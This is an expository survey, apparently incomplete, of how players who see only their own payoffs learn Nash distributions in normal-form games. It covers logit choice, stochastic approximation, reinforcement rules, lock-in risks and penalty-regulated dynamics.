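# Learning Nash distributions from one's own payoffs: penalty-based, reinforcement and logit update rules in normal-form games

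## Games, payoff-only learning and Nash distributions

Research on learning in games studies how players reach an equilibrium by playing a game repeatedly and adjusting their actions. In the oldest model, fictitious play (1951), each player counts the actions her opponents have chosen and plays the best reply to those counts. Much of the later work studies how well players can do with less information. In payoff-based, or payoff-only, learning, a player observes only her own actions and the payoffs she received. She need not know how payoffs are determined, or even that she is playing a game.

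A driver who takes one of two roads to work, for example, learns how long that road took that morning but nothing about the other. Cominetti, Melo and Sorin (2010) model such drivers in *A payoff-based learning procedure and its application to traffic games*. Engineers face the same constraint when they design networks. Coucheney, Gaujal and Mertikopoulos (2013), in *Penalty-Regulated Dynamics and Robust Learning Procedures in Games*, look for update rules that each user of a road or wireless network can run using only her own results.

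In both settings, the hope is that simple adjustments by each individual will lead the whole group to settle at a predictable point. When the rules make every choice partly random, that point is a Nash distribution, a smoothed version of the Nash equilibrium.

### Games and their equilibria

In a finite normal-form game, each player has a finite set of actions and a payoff function that assigns a number to every combination of the players' actions. The players choose at the same time. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and a pure strategy puts all the probability on one of them. Here πᵢ is player i's mixed strategy, π₋ᵢ is the other players' strategies, and rᵢ(a, π₋ᵢ) is player i's expected payoff from action a when the others randomise independently according to π₋ᵢ.

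A Nash equilibrium is a profile of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. An equivalent condition, which matters more for learning, is that every action a player uses with positive probability earns her the highest expected payoff available against the other players' strategies, π₋ᵢ. John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, though some games have equilibria only in mixed strategies.

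Most convergence proofs cover games with special structure, such as zero-sum games, in which the players' payoffs always sum to zero. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. The only equilibrium has both players choosing heads half the time.

In a partnership game all players receive the same payoff. The simplest one with a coordination problem is the matching game, in which two players each have two actions, and each gets 1 if their actions match and 0 otherwise. It has three Nash equilibria: both players choose the first action, both choose the second, or both choose each action with probability one half and so match only half the time.

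Potential games are a wider class that contains the partnership games. Here a single function U of the joint strategy records every player's gain from a change of action:

rᵢ(a, π₋ᵢ) − rᵢ(b, π₋ᵢ) = U(a, π₋ᵢ) − U(b, π₋ᵢ)

for every player i and every pair of actions a and b. In a partnership game U is simply the common payoff. The prisoner's dilemma shows that the players' interests need not coincide. Suppose two suspects get 2 each if both stay silent and 1 each if both confess, while a lone confessor gets 3 and her silent partner 0. Confessing always adds exactly 1 to a suspect's own payoff, so the number of confessions serves as U. The pure Nash equilibria of a potential game are the pure profiles at which U has a local maximum, and in this case that is the profile where both confess, although both would prefer joint silence.

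### What a player can observe

Fictitious play requires a player to see her opponents' past actions and to know her own payoff function, so that she can turn a forecast of their behaviour into a best reply. Smooth fictitious play, which adds some randomness to the reply, has the same requirements. Cominetti and colleagues point out a milder assumption, that after each round a player learns her payoff and the payoff that every other action would have brought. A driver with a reliable traffic report for all roads is in roughly this position, and many procedures that aim to eliminate regret use information of this kind. In payoff-only learning, a player observes only the payoff of the action she took.

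A standard trick partly makes up for the loss. Suppose a player chose action a with probability p(a) and received R. She writes down R/p(a) for that action and zero for all the others. Her chance of making the entry is p(a), so its average is p(a) × R/p(a) = R, the correct value. This gives her an unbiased estimate of the full list of payoffs from a single payoff. The estimate is volatile, because an action with a probability of one in a hundred produces an entry a hundred times its payoff whenever it is played. Cominetti and colleagues don't use this trick and update only the action played.

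Whichever way a player processes her payoffs, she faces a difficulty that a lone learner does not. Leslie and Collins (2002), in *Convergent Multiple-Timescales Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Normal Form Games*, start from the usual way of estimating what an action is worth. The player holds an action value Q(a) for each action, and after playing a and receiving R she sets

Q(a) ← Q(a) + λ(R − Q(a)),

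where the step size λ is the weight on the newest observation. If payoffs come from fixed distributions, if she tries every action infinitely often, and if the steps shrink at a suitable rate, these values converge with probability 1 to the true averages. In a game the payoffs do not come from fixed distributions. The other players are learning too, so the average that she is trying to estimate moves while she estimates it.

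### Why a plain maximum fails

Even if the estimates are perfect, a player who always takes the action with the highest value cannot settle at a mixed equilibrium. Leslie and Collins give two reasons. One is that all the actions she uses at the equilibrium are equally good. In matching pennies, for example, heads and tails are both worth 0 to each player at equilibrium, so she has no reason to play heads half the time rather than nine times in ten. But her opponent is willing to randomise only because she plays heads exactly half the time.

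The other reason is that a player who always picks the action with the highest estimated payoff can switch abruptly when her estimates change slightly. If she values heads at 0.001 and tails at −0.001, she plays heads every time, and a tiny revision of those numbers makes her play tails every time. Because averages of sampled payoffs almost never tie exactly, she hardly ever plays a mixed strategy. Coucheney and colleagues add that exact ties, when they occur, need a separate tie-breaking rule, and that in continuous time a noisy payoff can make the path of play thoroughly discontinuous.

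### Smooth best responses and logit choice

The usual remedy is to reward the player slightly for randomising. Her smooth best response to π₋ᵢ is the mixed strategy πᵢ that maximises

rᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) + τvᵢ(πᵢ),

where vᵢ is a smooth, strictly concave function and τ > 0 is the temperature, the weight on randomness. Concavity ensures that there is exactly one maximiser, so ties need no special treatment. The slope of vᵢ must also become infinite as any probability approaches zero, which keeps every action in use. As τ falls towards zero the smooth best response approaches an ordinary best response, and as τ grows without limit it approaches the uniform distribution.

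The expected payoff rᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) is the average of the action values, weighted by the player's own probabilities, so the other players' strategies affect the problem only through those values. A player with good estimates Q(a) can compute her smooth best response without knowing who her opponents are, which makes smooth best responses usable in payoff-only learning.

The most common choice for vᵢ is entropy, −Σ p(a) ln p(a), which is largest when all probabilities are equal. The player then maximises

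Σ p(a)Q(a) − τ Σ p(a) ln p(a)

subject to the probabilities summing to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each p(a) equal to a common multiplier μ gives Q(a) − τ(ln p(a) + 1) = μ. Hence ln p(a) equals Q(a)/τ plus a constant that is the same for all actions, and

p(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(b)/τ),

with the sum running over all actions b. This is logit choice. Only differences between values matter, since adding the same amount to every Q(a) cancels out. With two actions worth 1 and 0, the better one gets probability 0.52 at τ = 10, 0.73 at τ = 1 and 0.98 at τ = 0.25. Some papers write β for 1/τ, so that a high β means little randomness.

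Entropy is a convenient smoothing function, but Coucheney and colleagues list several alternatives, which they write as penalties with the opposite sign. One is the Burg entropy, where vᵢ is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities. At τ = 0.25 and with the same two values, 1 and 0, it gives the better action a probability of only 0.81. The effect of a given temperature therefore depends on the smoothing function.

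Logit choice can also arise without deliberate randomisation. Suppose that before each choice a random disturbance ε(a) is added to the value Q(a) of each action, and the player takes the action with the highest disturbed value Q(a) + ε(a). Her choices look random to an observer who cannot see the disturbances. If the disturbances are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution with scale τ (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, which arises in the statistics of extreme values), the choice probabilities are exactly the logit ones. With two actions, for example, the difference between the disturbances has a logistic distribution, so the chance that action a beats action b is 1/(1 + exp(−(Q(a) − Q(b))/τ)), which is the logit formula.

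As Cominetti and colleagues describe, the choice probabilities produced by any disturbances with a continuous distribution also maximise expected payoff minus some convex penalty on the mixed strategy. This penalty is a standard transform of the expected maximum, E[max(Q(a) + ε(a))]. For Gumbel disturbances, it is negative entropy times τ, up to a constant. The same update rule can therefore be read as deliberate exploration or as plain maximisation by someone whose tastes or perceptions fluctuate.

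### Nash distributions

A Nash distribution is a profile in which every player's mixed strategy is a smooth best response to the others' strategies. That is, πᵢ = βᵢ(π₋ᵢ) for each i, where βᵢ is player i's smooth best response. The term comes from the learning literature. Economists call the same object a quantal response equilibrium, a name introduced by McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, where they fitted the model to data from laboratory experiments. They proved that one always exists. This follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, because smooth best responses define a continuous map from the set of strategy profiles into itself, and such a map must leave some profile unchanged.

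A Nash distribution is also an ordinary Nash equilibrium of a modified game that adds τvᵢ(πᵢ) to each player's payoff. This gives a simple bound on how much payoff a player loses in the original game by not playing a best response. Under logit choice, her strategy maximises expected payoff plus τ times entropy, and a pure strategy has zero entropy. Her loss is therefore at most τ times the entropy of her strategy, and so at most τ ln m if she has m actions. With two actions and τ = 0.25, the bound is about 0.17. The bound goes to zero with τ, so any limit of Nash distributions as τ → 0 is a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

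The converse, that every Nash equilibrium can be approached by Nash distributions, holds for almost every game. Leslie and Collins rely on the game theorist John Harsanyi, who showed in 1973 that small random disturbances to payoffs can account for mixed equilibria. As the disturbances shrink, the equilibria of the disturbed games approach those of the original. One exception is a game in which both players get 1 if both choose the first action and 0 otherwise. Both choosing the second action is a Nash equilibrium, because neither player can gain by switching alone. But the first action is never worse than the second, so logit choice always gives it a probability of at least one half, and no sequence of logit Nash distributions can approach that equilibrium. This fits McKelvey and Palfrey's result that logit Nash distributions approach only a subset of the Nash equilibria.

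They also found that in generic games, meaning all but a negligible set, the logit version selects one Nash equilibrium. To find it, one starts at a very high temperature, where the only Nash distribution is close to uniform play, and follows that distribution continuously as the temperature falls. A learning process at a fixed temperature may not end up on this path.

Harsanyi's disturbances also differ in purpose, since they are a device that disappears in the limit. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) stress in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* that the random elements in quantal response models stay. They also stay in most learning rules. Leslie and Collins, for example, use "convergence" to mean convergence to a Nash distribution at a fixed temperature.

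The concept has been criticised as a description of human behaviour. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) showed that even under strong assumptions about the disturbances, some version of it can fit any distribution of behaviour in any normal-form game. This objection is weaker for an engineer who wants a target for an algorithm, because she chooses the smoothing function herself. It is also weaker once an analyst commits to logit choice, which in the matching game, for instance, rules out one player favouring the first action while the other favours the second.

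### The matching game at different temperatures

Let p and q be the probabilities with which the two players of the matching game choose their first action. The first player expects q from her first action and 1 − q from her second. Under logit choice a Nash distribution must satisfy

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(2q − 1)/τ)) and q = 1/(1 + exp(−(2p − 1)/τ)).

It helps to measure how far each player leans towards the first action, with x = 2p − 1 and y = 2q − 1. The conditions become x = tanh(y/2τ) and y = tanh(x/2τ), where tanh is an increasing S-shaped function with slope 1 at zero. The two players must lean equally. If x were larger than y, then tanh(x/2τ) would be larger than tanh(y/2τ), which would make y larger than x. So x = y, and a single equation remains:

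x = tanh(x/2τ).

Zero always solves the equation, so both players choosing at random is a Nash distribution at every temperature. Whether there are others depends on the slope at the origin of the curve on the equation's right-hand side, which is 1/(2τ). If τ is at least 0.5, the slope is at most 1, and since the curve flattens away from zero, it never meets the straight line again. If τ is below 0.5, the curve starts out steeper than the line but later flattens, so it crosses the line once on each side of zero.

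| Temperature τ | Probability of the first action (same for both players) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.145, 0.5 or 0.855 |
| 0.25 | 0.021, 0.5 or 0.979 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005, 0.5 or 0.99995 |

Above τ = 0.5 the players have only one Nash distribution, in which they match half the time, as if they had learned nothing. At τ = 0.25 they can instead play a lopsided Nash distribution and match about 96 per cent of the time. As τ falls further, the three Nash distributions approach the three Nash equilibria.

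The symmetry of the game makes it an atypical example of McKelvey and Palfrey's selection. As τ falls, the unique high-temperature solution stays at p = 0.5 and leads to the mixed equilibrium, the worst of the three for both players. If matching on the first action is worth slightly more than 1, the high-temperature solution lies a little above one half, cannot cross one half as τ falls, and ends with both players choosing the first action.

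### How random learning follows a differential equation

Solving for the Nash distributions says nothing about whether players who see only their own payoffs will get to one, or to which. The standard tool for that question is stochastic approximation, a theory of random processes whose steps become smaller and smaller. Nearly all the rules in this field fit the form

Xₙ₊₁ = Xₙ + λₙ(F(Xₙ) + Uₙ₊₁).

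Here Xₙ is everything the players carry from one round to the next, such as their strategies or action values, and λₙ is the step size. F(Xₙ) is the average direction of change from the present state. Uₙ₊₁ is noise with mean zero given the history up to round n.

A running average is a simple example. Suppose an action gives a payoff of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, and a player updates its value in round n by Q ← Q + (R − Q)/n. The correction R − Q is the sum of a systematic part, 0.6 − Q, and noise, R − 0.6. Dropping the noise and treating the small steps as continuous motion gives the mean dynamics of the process, dQ/dt = 0.6 − Q, whose solutions all approach 0.6. Time in this equation is the sum of the steps so far, which grows like the logarithm of n when the steps are 1/n. One unit of time therefore covers about 1,700 rounds starting from round 1,000, and about 1.7 million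 starting from round 1,000,000. Later units contain more shocks, each of them smaller, so the noise within a unit cancels out more completely.

The step sizes must meet two conditions. Their sum must be infinite, or the process could stop before reaching its target. The sum of their squares must be finite, because the variance of the accumulated noise is roughly proportional to that sum, and the remaining noise then shrinks to zero. Steps of 1/n meet both conditions. Constant steps of 0.1 fail the second, so the value keeps fluctuating indefinitely. Steps of 1/n² fail the first and can leave the value short of its target.

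Michel Benaïm's 1999 lecture notes, *Dynamics of stochastic approximation algorithms*, set out the modern theory. Suppose the differential equation starts from the current state of the random process, and consider the largest gap between the two over the next T units of time. If the noise is well behaved and F does not change too sharply, then for any fixed T this gap tends to zero with probability 1 as the starting time tends to infinity. The process may still drift gradually from one solution to another, but the drift over any fixed window becomes negligible.

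If the differential equation has a global attractor, a single rest point that attracts solutions from everywhere, the random process converges to that point with probability 1. If a rest point attracts only nearby solutions, the process converges to it with positive probability, provided the process can always still reach the region from which solutions flow to that point.

Where there are several rest points, a Lyapunov function does much of the work. This is a quantity that moves in one direction along every solution except at rest points, which rules out cycles. Consider the equation dπᵢ/dt = βᵢ(π₋ᵢ) − πᵢ, in which each player's strategy moves steadily towards her smooth best response. It is the mean dynamics of smooth fictitious play, among other rules. For partnership games, Leslie and Collins use the function

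L(π) = r(π) + τ Σ vᵢ(πᵢ),

the common payoff plus everyone's smoothing terms. Hold the other players fixed and L is a concave function of πᵢ with its peak exactly at player i's smooth best response. Moving straight towards the peak of a concave function raises it. All the players do this at once, and in continuous time their contributions simply add, so L rises until every player is at her smooth best response.

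In the matching game at τ = 0.25, L is about 0.85 at the uniform Nash distribution and about 1.01 at each of the lopsided ones. L increases along every solution of the equation that starts elsewhere, and the solution converges to one of these three points. The random process must also converge to one of them, because they are isolated and vanishingly small disturbances cannot keep returning it to lower values of L. Without a Lyapunov function, convergence is not guaranteed. Pemantle, in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, notes that stochastic approximation processes can and do follow cycles when their mean dynamics have them.

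The Lyapunov function alone does not exclude the uniform Nash distribution, so we also need to examine the differential equation near it. If both players lean slightly towards the same action, each one's smooth best response leans further, and the deviation grows at rate 1/(2τ) − 1. At τ = 0.25 the rate is 1, so a shared lean of 0.001 becomes about 0.0027 after one unit of time. If they lean in opposite directions, the deviation decays. A rest point with at least one direction of growth is linearly unstable, and a solution of the differential equation reaches it only from exceptional starting positions.

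Randomness normally keeps the learning process off those exceptional paths. Pemantle's argument in one dimension, for steps of 1/n, shows why. Convergence to an unstable point has probability zero if, at every stage and whatever has happened so far, the process has at least some fixed positive chance of escape. This is because, if the process were going to converge, its chance of escape given its history would have to shrink to zero. Suppose the process is very close to the unstable point at round n. Each later round k adds noise with variance of order 1/k², and these variances sum to order 1/n, so there is a fixed chance that noise alone carries the process a distance of order 1/√n from the point. The average motion then pushes it outwards, and the remaining noise is also only of order 1/√n, so there is some fixed chance that the noise never brings it back.

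Pemantle illustrates this with an urn of red and black balls. At each turn someone draws three balls with replacement and then adds a ball of the majority colour. An even split is an unstable rest point of the mean dynamics, and the share of red balls goes to 0 or 1 with probability 1. In the matching game at low temperature, a small early imbalance that arises by chance likewise reinforces itself.

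The argument requires noise that pushes the process in every direction and does not fade too fast near the unstable point. Pemantle remarks that it is easy to construct a process that converges to a point its mean dynamics repel, and some natural learning rules come close to doing so. Leslie and Collins point to rules in which payoffs change the mixed strategy directly and the only randomness comes from that strategy. As the strategy approaches a pure one, the player almost always repeats the same action, the noise fades, and play can get stuck at a combination of actions that is not an equilibrium.

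## Reinforcing whichever action paid off

In the oldest payoff-only rules, a player makes an action more likely after it yields a payoff, and a larger payoff produces a larger increase. These rules use neither action values nor a smoothing term. Bush and Mosteller built a psychological theory of learning on this idea in the 1950s. Engineers later arrived at a similar rule for learning automata, which are simple devices that choose among a few actions by trial and error.

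Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. A player who chose an action with probability x and received the payoff u raises that probability to

x + γu(1 − x),

where the step size γ is also between 0 and 1, and she multiplies the probability of every other action by 1 − γu. If x = 0.6, u = 1 and γ = 0.1, for example, the new probability is 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.64, and with two actions the other one falls from 0.4 to 0.36. A payoff of zero changes nothing, which is why engineers call this the linear reward-inaction scheme.

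An action that pays 0.5 becomes more likely each time the player plays it, even if another action would have paid 1, because she never compares payoffs. The better action has an advantage only because each play reinforces it more.

### The replicator equation

Sastry, Phansalkar and Thathachar (1994), in *Decentralized Learning of Nash Equilibria in Multi-Person Stochastic Games with Incomplete Information*, and Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, studied games in which every player uses this rule. To find its mean dynamics, let x(a) be a player's probability of choosing action a and u(a) its expected payoff against the others' current strategies. With probability x(a) she plays a, and x(a) then grows by γu(a)(1 − x(a)) on average. With probability x(b) she plays some other action b, and x(a) falls by γu(b)x(a) on average. Adding these up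 gives an average change of γx(a)(u(a) − ū), where ū = Σ x(b)u(b) is her average payoff over all her actions. Dividing by γ gives

dx(a)/dt = x(a)(u(a) − ū).

This is the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, where x(a) is the share of type a in a population and grows at a rate equal to the type's fitness minus the average fitness. Börgers and Sarin proved that the learning process converges to this equation in a continuous-time limit. In a working-paper version, they gave conditions for this result and found that a second effect, called probability matching, also enters when those conditions fail.

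The replicator equation contains no temperature, so any equilibrium it leads to is a Nash equilibrium rather than a smoothed version of one. In a potential game, the common function U rises along every solution. Each player contributes the variance of u(a) under her own mixed strategy to the rate of increase, and this variance is positive unless all the actions she uses are equally good. In matching pennies, however, if x and y are the players' probabilities of heads, the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) stays constant along every solution, so play circles the mixed equilibrium without converging to it.

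Every pure profile is also a rest point, because an action with zero probability stays at zero. Many of these profiles are not Nash equilibria. This does little harm in the differential equation, because the probability of an action that would pay more than the current ones grows as soon as it is positive. The random process leaves such profiles less reliably.

### How a player gets stuck on the worse action

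Suppose a single player chooses between action A, which always pays 1, and action B, which always pays 0.5. If x is her probability of choosing A, the mean dynamics are dx/dt = 0.5x(1 − x), and every solution that starts with x > 0 approaches x = 1. Her step size in round n is n^(−r), with r strictly between 0 and 1.

Now suppose that by chance she plays only B. Round k multiplies her probability of A by 1 − 0.5k^(−r). After n rounds that probability is therefore at most its starting value times

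exp(−0.5(1 + 2^(−r) + … + n^(−r))),

which shrinks roughly like exp(−n^(1−r)/(2(1 − r))). This is so fast that the sum of the probabilities over all rounds is finite. Her chance of playing B in every round is the product of the terms (1 − her probability of A in that round), and such a product is positive exactly when the sum of the probabilities is finite. So she plays B forever with positive probability. If r = 0.75 and she starts with equal probabilities, this happens about 3.5 per cent of the time, and she may also get stuck on B after having tried A.

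This happens even though steps of n^(−0.75) meet both usual conditions. Pemantle's argument against convergence to unstable points does not rule it out either, because the noise fades as she settles on B. The calculation extends to several players. With these steps, they can lock into any pure profile that gives each of them a positive payoff, even if it is not an equilibrium.

Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès (2004), in *When Can the Two-Armed Bandit Algorithm Be Trusted?*, worked out which step sizes are safe for one player. In their model A succeeds with probability p_A and B with a smaller probability p_B, and the player reinforces an action only when it succeeds. As long as the steps sum to infinity, she always ends up committed to one action, and her chance of ending with A is greater than her initial probability of choosing it. But she ends with B with positive probability whenever

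Σₙ (1 − p_Bγ₁)(1 − p_Bγ₂)…(1 − p_Bγₙ)

is finite. Apart from a constant factor, each term is her average probability of A after n rounds in which she played only B.

The sum is finite for steps that shrink like n^(−r) with r below 1, and for constant steps. Lamberton and colleagues showed that, with a constant step γ and an initial probability x of choosing A, the chance of ending with B is at least (1 − x)^(1/(p_Bγ)). If x = 0.5, p_B = 0.5 and γ = 0.5, this bound is about 6 per cent. They also proved that the chance of ending with B goes to zero as γ does. For p_A = 1, p_B = 0.5 and x = 0.5, their upper bound on that chance is about 4 per cent at γ = 0.01. An engineer may find this acceptable if the application can tolerate the slower learning that comes with a small step.

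Steps of the form C/(n + C) can eliminate the risk. If the player keeps choosing B, her probability of choosing A shrinks like n^(−Cp_B), and these probabilities sum to infinity when Cp_B ≤ 1. Lamberton and colleagues proved that, with these steps, the player is certain to end with A if and only if C ≤ 1/p_B. She does not know p_B, but C = 1 is always safe because p_B cannot exceed 1.

However, these steps make learning slow. In the averaged version of the rule, the gap between x and 1 shrinks like n^(−C(p_A − p_B)). If the two success rates are 0.6 and 0.5 and C = 1, the gap shrinks like n^(−0.1), so making it ten times smaller takes ten billion times as many rounds. The random process can be much faster. When C lies between 1/p_A and 1/p_B, the player can lock into A but not into B, and with positive probability she plays A in every round.

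*On ergodic two-armed bandits* (Tarrès and Vandekerkhove, 2012) extended the guarantee to successes that follow fixed sequences instead of random draws. With suitable step sizes, the player still finds the better action with probability 1 if each sequence's running average converges regularly enough. Players in a game can't be sure their payoffs meet this condition while the others are still learning.

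### Choosing in proportion to total payoffs

Alvin Roth and Ido Erev popularised a cumulative version of reinforcement in the 1990s to explain how people behave in laboratory games. The player keeps a sum q(a) for each action a, starting from a positive number. She chooses action a with probability q(a)/Q, where Q is the total of her sums, and then adds the payoff R she receives to q(a). Payoffs must be positive, or the sums could become negative.

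If the sums are 6 and 4 and the first action yields a payoff of 1, its probability rises from 0.6 to 7/11 (about 0.636). In general, the played action's probability goes from x to x + R(1 − x)/(Q + R). This is the earlier rule with a step size of 1/(Q + R), which shrinks as payoffs accumulate.

The automatic steps are small enough to prevent lock-in. Suppose again that A pays 1 and B pays 0.5, and that the player chooses only B. Her total grows by 0.5 per round, so her step size is close to 2/n. This corresponds to C = 2 = 1/0.5, the largest safe value in the family C/(n + C). The sum for A stays fixed while the total grows in proportion to n, so her probability of choosing A shrinks only like 1/n. These probabilities add up to infinity, so she is certain to try A again.

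A player may keep trying the better action without settling on it. Hopkins and Posch (2003) completed the argument for games in *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning*. In some profiles that are not equilibria, a player has an unused action that would pay more. If play stayed near such a profile, she would still choose that action infinitely often, so its sum would grow without limit. Once the sum is large enough, the reciprocal of the action's probability falls on average from round to round. A positive quantity that falls on average cannot go to infinity, so the probability cannot go to zero, and play cannot converge to the profile.

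Hopkins and Posch proved in this way that Erev–Roth learners who start with positive sums have zero probability of converging to a profile that is not a Nash equilibrium. In two-player games they also have zero probability of converging to a Nash equilibrium that is linearly unstable under the replicator equation. With more players the test needs a modified equation, because each player's steps depend on what she has earned. A player who earns 2 per round accumulates twice as much as one who earns 1, and her steps are half as large. Near a rest point the mean dynamics are therefore those of a version due to the biologist John Maynard Smith,

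dx(a)/dt = x(a)(u(a) − ū)/ū.

Hopkins and Posch showed that play in generic two-player partnership games converges with probability 1 to a pure Nash equilibrium. Their result also covers games that become partnership games after rescaling each player's payoffs and adding suitable constants. For example, in the matching game with payoffs of 2 for a match and 1 otherwise, the players end up always matching. Logit learners at a fixed temperature who settle on a lopsided Nash distribution would still occasionally fail to match.

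Less is known about other games. Beggs (2005), in *On the Convergence of Reinforcement Learning*, proved that when all players use the Erev–Roth rule, they stop playing strategies that iterated dominance rules out. In two-player constant-sum games, which include zero-sum games, their average payoffs converge to the value of the game, the highest payoff each can guarantee. He proved that their strategies also converge if the game has a unique equilibrium that is pure, or a unique mixed equilibrium and two actions per player. Hopkins and Posch point out that this does not extend easily to rescaled zero-sum games, because rescaling a player's payoffs also changes how fast she learns.

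The step size was easy to overlook in earlier work. Laslier, Topol and Walliser (2001) stated that in 2×2 games (two players with two actions each), this kind of learning does not converge to a profile outside the Nash equilibria. According to Hopkins and Posch, the conclusion was right, but the proof relied on Pemantle's theorem at points where the noise vanishes. An apparently harmless change to the rule can make the conclusion false. In a variant by the economist Brian Arthur, each player rescales her sums after every round so that they total Kn after n rounds. Posch (1997) proved that, in a game where one action always pays 2 and the other always pays 1, play under this variant can converge to the wrong profile if K is below 1. The lock-in calculation explains the threshold. If a player chooses only the action that pays 1, the probability of choosing the other shrinks like n^(−1/K), and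 the sum of these terms is finite when K is below 1. Posch also showed that such failures cannot occur in any 2×2 game if K is larger than every payoff.

Even under the original rule, the long-run choice probabilities are random when actions are equally good. If two actions always pay 1 and both sums start at 1, the player's choices behave like draws from a Pólya urn, where each ball drawn is returned with another of the same colour. Her probability of choosing the first action then converges to a random number uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. This happens because she sums payoffs instead of averaging them, so an action becomes more likely by being played often as well as by paying well.

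### When players also see the payoffs they missed

Funai (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Foregone Payoff Information in Normal Form Games*, studied an Erev–Roth learner who also sees the payoffs her other actions would have given. She adds these foregone payoffs to the sums for those actions, possibly multiplied by a factor δ between 0 and 1 to give them less weight than the payoffs she received. This is no longer payoff-only learning, but it shows how much the outcome depends on which actions a player reinforces.

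At δ = 1 every sum grows at a rate equal to the action's expected payoff, whether or not she plays it, and an action no longer gains from being popular. If play converges, it must therefore converge to a profile in which

x(a) = u(a)/Σ u(b),

so that each action's probability is proportional to its expected payoff. Funai proved that play does converge with probability 1 when the map from strategies to these proportions is a contraction, meaning that it always brings two different profiles closer together by at least a fixed factor. For δ below 1 he has a similar condition, with the foregone payoffs discounted.

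In the matching game with payoffs of 2 and 1, the condition holds for δ above about 0.65, and both players end up choosing each action half the time. They therefore match only half the time and earn 1.5 on average, while the payoff-only learners in Hopkins and Posch's result always match and earn 2. The extra information removes the self-reinforcement that let the players coordinate. In matching pennies with the same two payoffs, the condition is the same and play converges to the mixed equilibrium, whereas solutions of the replicator equation only circle it.

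The limit is a Nash equilibrium only when its probabilities are equal. If matching on the first action pays 3 instead of 2, players with δ = 1 choose that action with probability 0.62, while the game's mixed equilibrium has them choose it with probability one third. When one action always pays twice as much as the other, these players still choose the worse one a third of the time. Funai also proved convergence at δ = 1 in every 2×2 game, once payoffs are normalised so that a player's two possible payoffs add up to 1 for each action of her opponent.

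At δ = 1 the limit is always a regular quantal response equilibrium in the sense of Goeree and colleagues, in which better actions get higher probabilities. But it is not a Nash distribution as defined earlier, because proportional choice, unlike a smooth best response, depends on more than the differences between payoffs. Payoffs of 2 and 1 give the better action a probability of 0.67, while payoffs of 102 and 101 give it 0.502. Proportional choice also has no temperature to lower, so the players cannot move closer to a Nash equilibrium by reducing the randomness.

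### Adding a little experimentation

Payoff-only learners can avoid lock-in without carefully chosen step sizes if they keep experimenting. Suppose the player with actions worth 1 and 0.5 picks at random with probability 0.02 and otherwise follows her strategy x, updating x by the first rule in this section. At x = 0 she still plays A one time in a hundred and reinforces it, so B is no longer a rest point. The mean dynamics have a single rest point, at about x = 0.99, to which every solution converges. Her strategy converges to it with probability 1 even with step sizes of n^(−0.75), and she then plays A about 98 per cent of the time.

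Chasparis, Shamma and Rantzer, in *Perturbed Learning Automata in Potential Games*, used a more flexible form of this idea, in which the size of the perturbation depends on the current strategy. They gave conditions under which play converges to Nash equilibria from any starting point, without the designer having to fit the step sizes to the game's payoffs. In *Nonconvergence to saddle boundary points under perturbed reinforcement learning* (2015), they showed how such a perturbation can rule out convergence to pure profiles that are not Nash equilibria.

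Experimentation can also help with mixed equilibria. According to Funai, Hopkins (2002) proved that Erev–Roth learners who experiment converge to a perturbed equilibrium in 2×2 games whose only equilibrium is mixed. The perturbed equilibrium coincides with the Nash equilibrium only if the Nash equilibrium gives every action a probability of one half. In the mean dynamics, experimentation adds a term that pushes strategies away from the boundary. Coucheney and colleagues add such a term directly to the replicator equation, as a penalty.

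## Adding a penalty that keeps strategies mixed

Coucheney and colleagues prevent lock-in by adding a penalty term to the replicator equation. The term raises an action's probability when it is small, whether or not the player tries that action. They derive it from a model of how a player remembers payoffs and turns them into choices, and the derivation shows why play settles at Nash distributions. The model runs in continuous time and initially assumes that each player observes the current expected payoff of every action, including those she isn't using.

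### Discounted scores and penalised choices

Each player keeps a score y(a) for every action a. The score adds up the action's past payoffs, but a payoff from s units of time ago has only the weight exp(−Ts). At T = 0.25, for example, a payoff loses half its weight in about 2.8 units of time. If u(a) is the action's expected payoff against the others' current strategies, the score follows

dy(a)/dt = u(a) − Ty(a).

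The player then chooses the mixed strategy x that maximises

Σ x(a)y(a) − h(x),

where the penalty function h is convex and becomes infinitely steep as any probability approaches zero. This is a smooth best response to the scores at temperature 1, with h in place of −v. If h is negative entropy, Σ x(a) ln x(a), the player uses logit choice, and x(a) is proportional to exp(y(a)).

Coucheney and colleagues use the word "penalty" for both parts of the model. The discount rate T penalises old payoffs, while h penalises strategies that are close to pure. These are different things, but they interact. Suppose the payoffs stop changing. Each score then settles at u(a)/T, so the player maximises Σ x(a)u(a)/T − h(x), which is the same as maximising

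Σ x(a)u(a) − Th(x).

The discount rate T now acts as the temperature. When T is small, the player has a long memory and accumulates large scores, and the differences between these scores outweigh a penalty of fixed size.

To set memory and randomness separately, a designer can multiply the scores by a factor η before the choice, which makes the temperature at rest T/η. For example, with T = 1 and η = 1/τ, the score is a moving average of payoffs, like an ordinary action value, and the temperature is τ. Leslie and Collins had earlier derived the score equation as the mean dynamics of a rule for updating action values.

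### From scores to strategies

To find how the strategy itself moves under logit choice, start from ln x(a) = y(a) − ln Σ exp(y(b)). Differentiating both sides shows that the growth rate of a probability is the rate of change of its score, minus the average rate of change of all the scores, weighted by their probabilities. The score equation splits this difference into two parts. One is u(a) − ū, the action's payoff relative to the player's average payoff. The other is −T times the gap between y(a) and the average score. Since ln x(a) and y(a) differ by the same constant for all actions, that gap equals the gap between ln x(a) and its own average. Hence

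dx(a)/dt = x(a)(u(a) − ū) − Tx(a)(ln x(a) − Σ x(b) ln x(b)).

The first term is the replicator equation. The second doesn't depend on the game and moves probability from common actions to rare ones. As x(a) approaches zero, the second term's contribution to the growth rate goes to infinity, while the contribution of the payoffs stays bounded.

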